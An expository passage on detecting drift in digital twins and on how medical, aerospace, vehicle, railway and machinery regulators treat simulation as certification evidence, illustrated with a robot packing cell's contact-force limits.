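Suppose the friction in a gearbox rises by 1% a week and the twin refits itself every night. After a year, friction is about two-thirds higher, but the replay error is as low as on the first day. The cumulative sum never raises an alarm because each refit removes the mismatch before it can accumulate.

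*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) describes adapting a copy of the twin in the background and replacing the live twin only after the copy passes validation. This guards against bad updates, but a copy that accurately models a failing gearbox would also pass validation.

Engineers can catch the fault by running the drift test against a frozen copy of the twin from the last full validation. They can also set limits on the fitted parameters, so that high friction leads to a gearbox inspection instead of another update. Those limits have to allow for temperature, because cold can change a gearbox's friction about as much as this year of wear did.

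The update may also change the wrong part of the model. If somebody knocks a camera and the program can adjust only the arm's geometry, it can compensate by shifting the arm's base in the model. The twin then matches the images again, but its calculated distance between the arm and a fence is wrong.

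## When standards bodies and regulators accept simulation as evidence

Manufacturers often use simulation to prepare a product for a physical certification test, and they don't need permission to do so. *Certification by Analysis* (Santandrea, Damiano and Anisimov, 2025) distinguishes this from cases where the simulation itself counts as proof that the product meets the rules. In those cases, the certifier has to judge the model as well as the product, usually from a written report. Medical, aerospace, vehicle and railway bodies have developed procedures for this.

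### A medical standard applied to a packing cell

One widely used procedure is V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), which covers physics-based models of medical devices. Its main principle is that the evidence for a model should match the risk of relying on it. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains the steps, which would also work for a robot.

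Suppose a company wants to show that a robot arm in a packing cell can't press too hard on a worker's hand. A learned policy chooses the arm's movements, and a separate safety controller caps the arm's speed.

The company first states the *question of interest*, which should be narrow and about the real world rather than the model. Pathmanathan (2024), presenting the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) version of the procedure, gives "Is the device safe?" as an example that is too broad. A better question for the cell is whether the force stays below 140 N, the limit for a clamped hand, if the arm traps a hand against the table at the capped speed with the heaviest box in its gripper.

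The *context of use*, which comes next, is the model's role alongside other evidence. The company could simulate 200 combinations of posture and contact point and then measure the five with the highest predicted forces, or it could submit the simulated forces alone.

The choice affects the *model risk*, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. The consequence is an injured hand either way, but the model has much more influence if nobody measures anything. It still has some influence in the first plan, because the engineers would measure the wrong five contacts if the model ranked them wrongly. ASME (2026) lists a new worked example of a similar plan, where engineers use a model to find the worst-case size of a knee-implant part for fatigue testing.

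The company then sets *credibility goals* in proportion to the risk. In Pathmanathan's example, a bench test's grade depends on whether the test used one sample, several, or enough to be statistically relevant. For the cell, the company might require measurements on three arms and predictions no more than 25 N too low.

*Verification* comes before any comparison with reality. Engineers can check the code on a collision with a known answer, such as two masses and a spring. They also have to check the time step, by shortening it until the result stops changing. With an effective mass of 10 kg and a tissue stiffness of 75 N/mm, the force on a clamped hand peaks after 18 milliseconds. A simulator with steps of 1/120 of a second takes only two steps in that time, so it could easily get the peak wrong.

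For *validation*, they run the real arm into a measuring device and simulate the same contacts. They report the difference between the two forces and its uncertainty, which comes from the measurements and from the model's assumptions, numerical errors and inputs. If the tissue could be 20% stiffer than assumed, for example, the force could be about 10% higher. If real forces may exceed predictions by 25 N, the company should accept only predictions up to 115 N. In the two-mass model, that lowers the speed cap from 0.16 to 0.13 m/s.

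The last step is *applicability*, or how closely the validation tests match the context of use. Tests with an empty gripper near the robot's base are weak evidence of how the robot will behave with a heavy box at full reach. Measuring force on a spring and a rubber pad is also not the same as measuring injury to a hand.

Adding detail to the model doesn't necessarily help. Viceconti and colleagues point out that a more complex model usually needs more parameters, some of them uncertain, and can make basic errors harder to find.

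Even a model that passes every step predicts only how hard the arm presses at a given speed, posture and load, so the company still has to test the speed cap separately.

### Medical, aerospace, vehicle and railway rules

The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) is final guidance that builds on the V&V 40 standard. V&V 40 implicitly assumes that companies will validate their models with new, well-controlled bench tests, but the FDA recognizes eight categories of evidence, including results from patients and from calibration. The FDA recommends that companies ask for feedback on their plan before collecting the evidence, which makes it harder to lower their credibility goals afterward. The guidance doesn't specify what level of credibility is enough.

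The FDA guidance also excludes standalone statistical and machine-learning models, and in a hybrid it covers only the physics-based parts. It would therefore not cover a video model that predicts a robot's camera images. In a hybrid like KlaskTron's, it would cover the physics engine but not the neural network that replaces the motor. The FDA might still accept a model outside the guidance, but a company would have to defend it another way.

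NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations, scores each one from 0 to 4 on a list of factors and compares each score with a target. Santandrea and colleagues report that the March 2024 edition scores a model's development separately from its use. Development factors include verification and validation, while use factors include similarity to past applications and the quality of the new input data. This would suit robotics, where laboratories use the same few simulators for very different tasks. A simulator with excellent validation for walking could still score badly when used to predict a grasp.

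The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, turn similar ideas into legal requirements. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a manufacturer that uses virtual tests must:

- keep every version of the simulation tools that produced data for certification
- identify the parameters that affect the results most, and show that it calibrated them robustly
- justify the difference it tolerates between simulated and real results
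- estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where needed
- be able to rerun any test that has random elements and get the same result

The authority must assess this documentation and may run its own physical tests. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for agreement between simulation and reality, so two manufacturers could justify different tolerances. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking, but left the section on simulation unchanged.

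The UN's vehicle forum approved its first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and a Global Technical Regulation suited to other systems, such as that of the United States. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The UN (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

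The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarizes the draft of the second text, which combines simulation with track and road tests and requires that people understand the simulation tools' limits. According to meeting reports published with UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a draft guide to both texts, the two rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring in service. Simulation results therefore support a safety argument but do not earn a pass by themselves.

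The same forum is discussing virtual testing for its other vehicle rules. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports on a May workshop, which concluded that virtual testing should remain an alternative to physical testing. Participants still had to agree on credibility levels, safety margins and the skills that auditors need.

Unlike the others, CEN's *Railway applications*, a draft European standard from January 2026, provides two lookup tables. The first combines a system's novelty and complexity into a design level from 1 to 4. The second combines that level with the severity of the worst consequence, also rated from 1 to 4, to give the level of credibility the simulation needs. An assessor might rate a packing arm that runs a fixed program as low in novelty and medium in complexity, which gives a design level of 2. If the arm could severely injure someone but not kill them,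 the consequence level is 2 and the required credibility is also level 2. Replacing the program with a learned policy could raise the novelty to high and the required credibility to level 3. A humanoid that could kill someone by falling on them would need level 4.

The railway tables are easy to apply, but they don't account for how much the decision relies on the model. Under V&V 40, a plan to measure the five worst contacts lowers the model risk, but in the railway draft the target stays the same unless the simulation's purpose changes the consequence rating. The draft isn't binding, and CEN lists October 2027 as its publication date.

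### What robot and machinery rules say

None of these frameworks applies to an ordinary packing robot. The FDA's guidance does cover physics-based simulations submitted for surgical robots, because those robots are medical devices.

In the EU, a packing cell comes under the Machinery Directive until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces it. Both require the manufacturer to assess the risks and keep a technical file showing how the machine meets the safety requirements. The file can contain calculations as well as test results, so a manufacturer may include a simulation. But the new regulation has no counterpart to the vehicle rules' section on simulation credibility. It doesn't set out how accurate a simulation has to be or when it can replace a physical test.

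For most machines, the manufacturer checks conformity itself. The new regulation requires an outside body to check certain machines whose safety functions depend on self-evolving behavior based on machine learning. In the packing cell, a conventional program enforces the speed cap, which is the safety function, so the learned policy alone might not trigger that requirement.

ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for industrial robot installations, is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It contains the limits for contact between robots and people, and ISO/PAS 5672 covers how to measure that contact physically. The speed formula in ISO/TS 15066 makes calculation a recognized part of design, but that doesn't establish that a certifier would accept a multibody simulation instead of a measurement.

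ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. It can't require or permit anything until it is final. Its drafters have a good reason to consider simulation, because a humanoid falling on a person can't be tested safely with volunteers, but they have very little data to validate a simulated fall.

| Rules | Required | Permitted | Left open |
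|---|---|---|---|
| EU vehicle rules | Evidence of credibility for any simulation used in validation | Virtual tests within the range where the tool is credible | How closely simulation and reality must agree |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A risk assessment and a technical file | Calculations in the file | When a simulation can replace a physical test |
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | For conformity, contact forces and pressures within the limits | Calculating speeds during design | How to show that a contact simulation is credible |
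| Humanoid standard (draft) | Nothing yet | Nothing yet | Whether simulated falls will count |

An entry under "left open" means the rules neither ban nor accept that use of simulation. A company that wants to rely on simulated contact forces would have to persuade its certifier case by case, and another certifier might decide differently. V&V 40 would be a sensible structure for that argument, but it is a medical standard, and citing it would not legally entitle the company to approval.

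### The dispute over simulation-based approval

One reason to accept simulation is that a simulator can try far more postures than engineers have time to measure. Physical tests usually cover only a few samples in laboratory conditions, and CEN's draft says that weather, geography and the difficulty of creating faults also limit what they can cover. Simulation also exposes nobody to danger, and an assessor can replay a simulated failure exactly.

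Different people can get different answers from simulation even when each run can be replayed exactly. Santandrea and colleagues describe two parallel studies of steel beams exposed to fire, one using physical tests and the other simulation. Both followed the applicable standards. The simulated results varied more between laboratories and were less cautious in about 13% of cases. Test laboratories need accreditation that covers their measurement errors, but simulation providers have no equivalent requirement. Santandrea and colleagues conclude that certification needs specific criteria for simulations, but they don't conclude that physical tests are always more reliable.

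Certifiers typically receive reports but not the models behind them. Even the manufacturer may not understand the whole model. In *Towards Continuous Simulation Credibility Assessment*, Ahmann, Le and colleagues note that suppliers often deliver parts of a simulation as black boxes, without the assumptions or test records. A robot arm's motor model could easily be one of these parts.

Independent access to the simulation would help. To protect trade secrets, a manufacturer could give the certifier a working copy with the code hidden, and the certifier could run it with any posture, speed or load. This would reveal implausible behavior, such as a force that falls when the speed rises, but not whether plausible forces are correct. Certifiers also can't maintain expertise in every simulation program.

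A manufacturer that knows which contacts the certifier will compare can tune friction, stiffness and damping until the simulation matches them. The model may then be wrong for other contacts. For example, in the cube-tossing study by Acosta and colleagues, each physics engine matched the tosses best with a different friction coefficient, and none of these matched the measured value. Manufacturers can also tune products to physical tests, as carmakers did when they programmed diesel engines to pass emissions tests.

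A blind prediction test makes this kind of tuning much harder:

1. The manufacturer freezes the model and gives the certifier a copy.
2. The certifier chooses 20 contacts at random from the range the manufacturer wants to cover.
3. The manufacturer submits a predicted force and a margin of error for each one.
4. An independent laboratory measures the forces.

Even if all 20 measurements fall within the margins, the model could still miss in up to about 15% of contacts, by the 3/n rule. The test is therefore good at exposing a badly tuned model but can't rule out uncommon errors. If the model fails and the manufacturer adjusts it, the certifier needs 20 new contacts, because the old ones are no longer blind.

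The EU vehicle rules let the authority run its own physical tests, but their section on simulation doesn't require predictions to be made before the tests. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposed explanation of the UN rules, allows the assessor's confirmatory tests to be virtual. If those tests run on the manufacturer's own simulator, an error in the simulator could affect both the original result and the confirmation.

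**Use outside the tested range.** Santandrea and colleagues describe how RISE, a Swedish research institute, certifies scaffolding. Engineers load a real scaffold 8 m high until it fails, and accept the model if its failure load and deformations are within 10% of the measurements. They then use the model to calculate the strength of a scaffold 24 m high, which would be difficult to test. The institute has used this method for more than two decades. The 10% figure describes only the error at 8 m, and a taller scaffold could buckle in a way that the shorter one can't.

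The packing cell could have the same problem at higher speeds. Suppose the gripper has a soft pad that can compress by 2 mm and is as stiff as the hand. With a 10 kg effective mass and a clamped hand, the pad compresses by 1.6 mm at 0.2 m/s. At 0.3 m/s it would have to compress by 2.4 mm, so it bottoms out and the force rises more steeply. A model with no limit on the pad's compression would match every measurement at 0.2 m/s but underestimate the force at 0.3 m/s.

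The EU vehicle rules respond to this with two requirements that are hard to reconcile. The assessment must define the limits within which the manufacturer can use the simulation, but the manufacturer must also choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the tools perform the same way outside those limits. No set of tests can establish that without an argument that the same physics applies there. In the case of the pad, a thickness measurement would refute that argument.

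A stricter certifier could approve the cell only up to the highest speed at which engineers had measured contacts, and require new measurements before any increase. The certifier would give up some of the breadth that makes simulation attractive, but could still use the simulator to search the postures within that range. Robot certifiers could also copy the vehicle rules' check after approval, which requires manufacturers to report every year whether safety on the road is consistent with what they showed before the vehicle went on sale.
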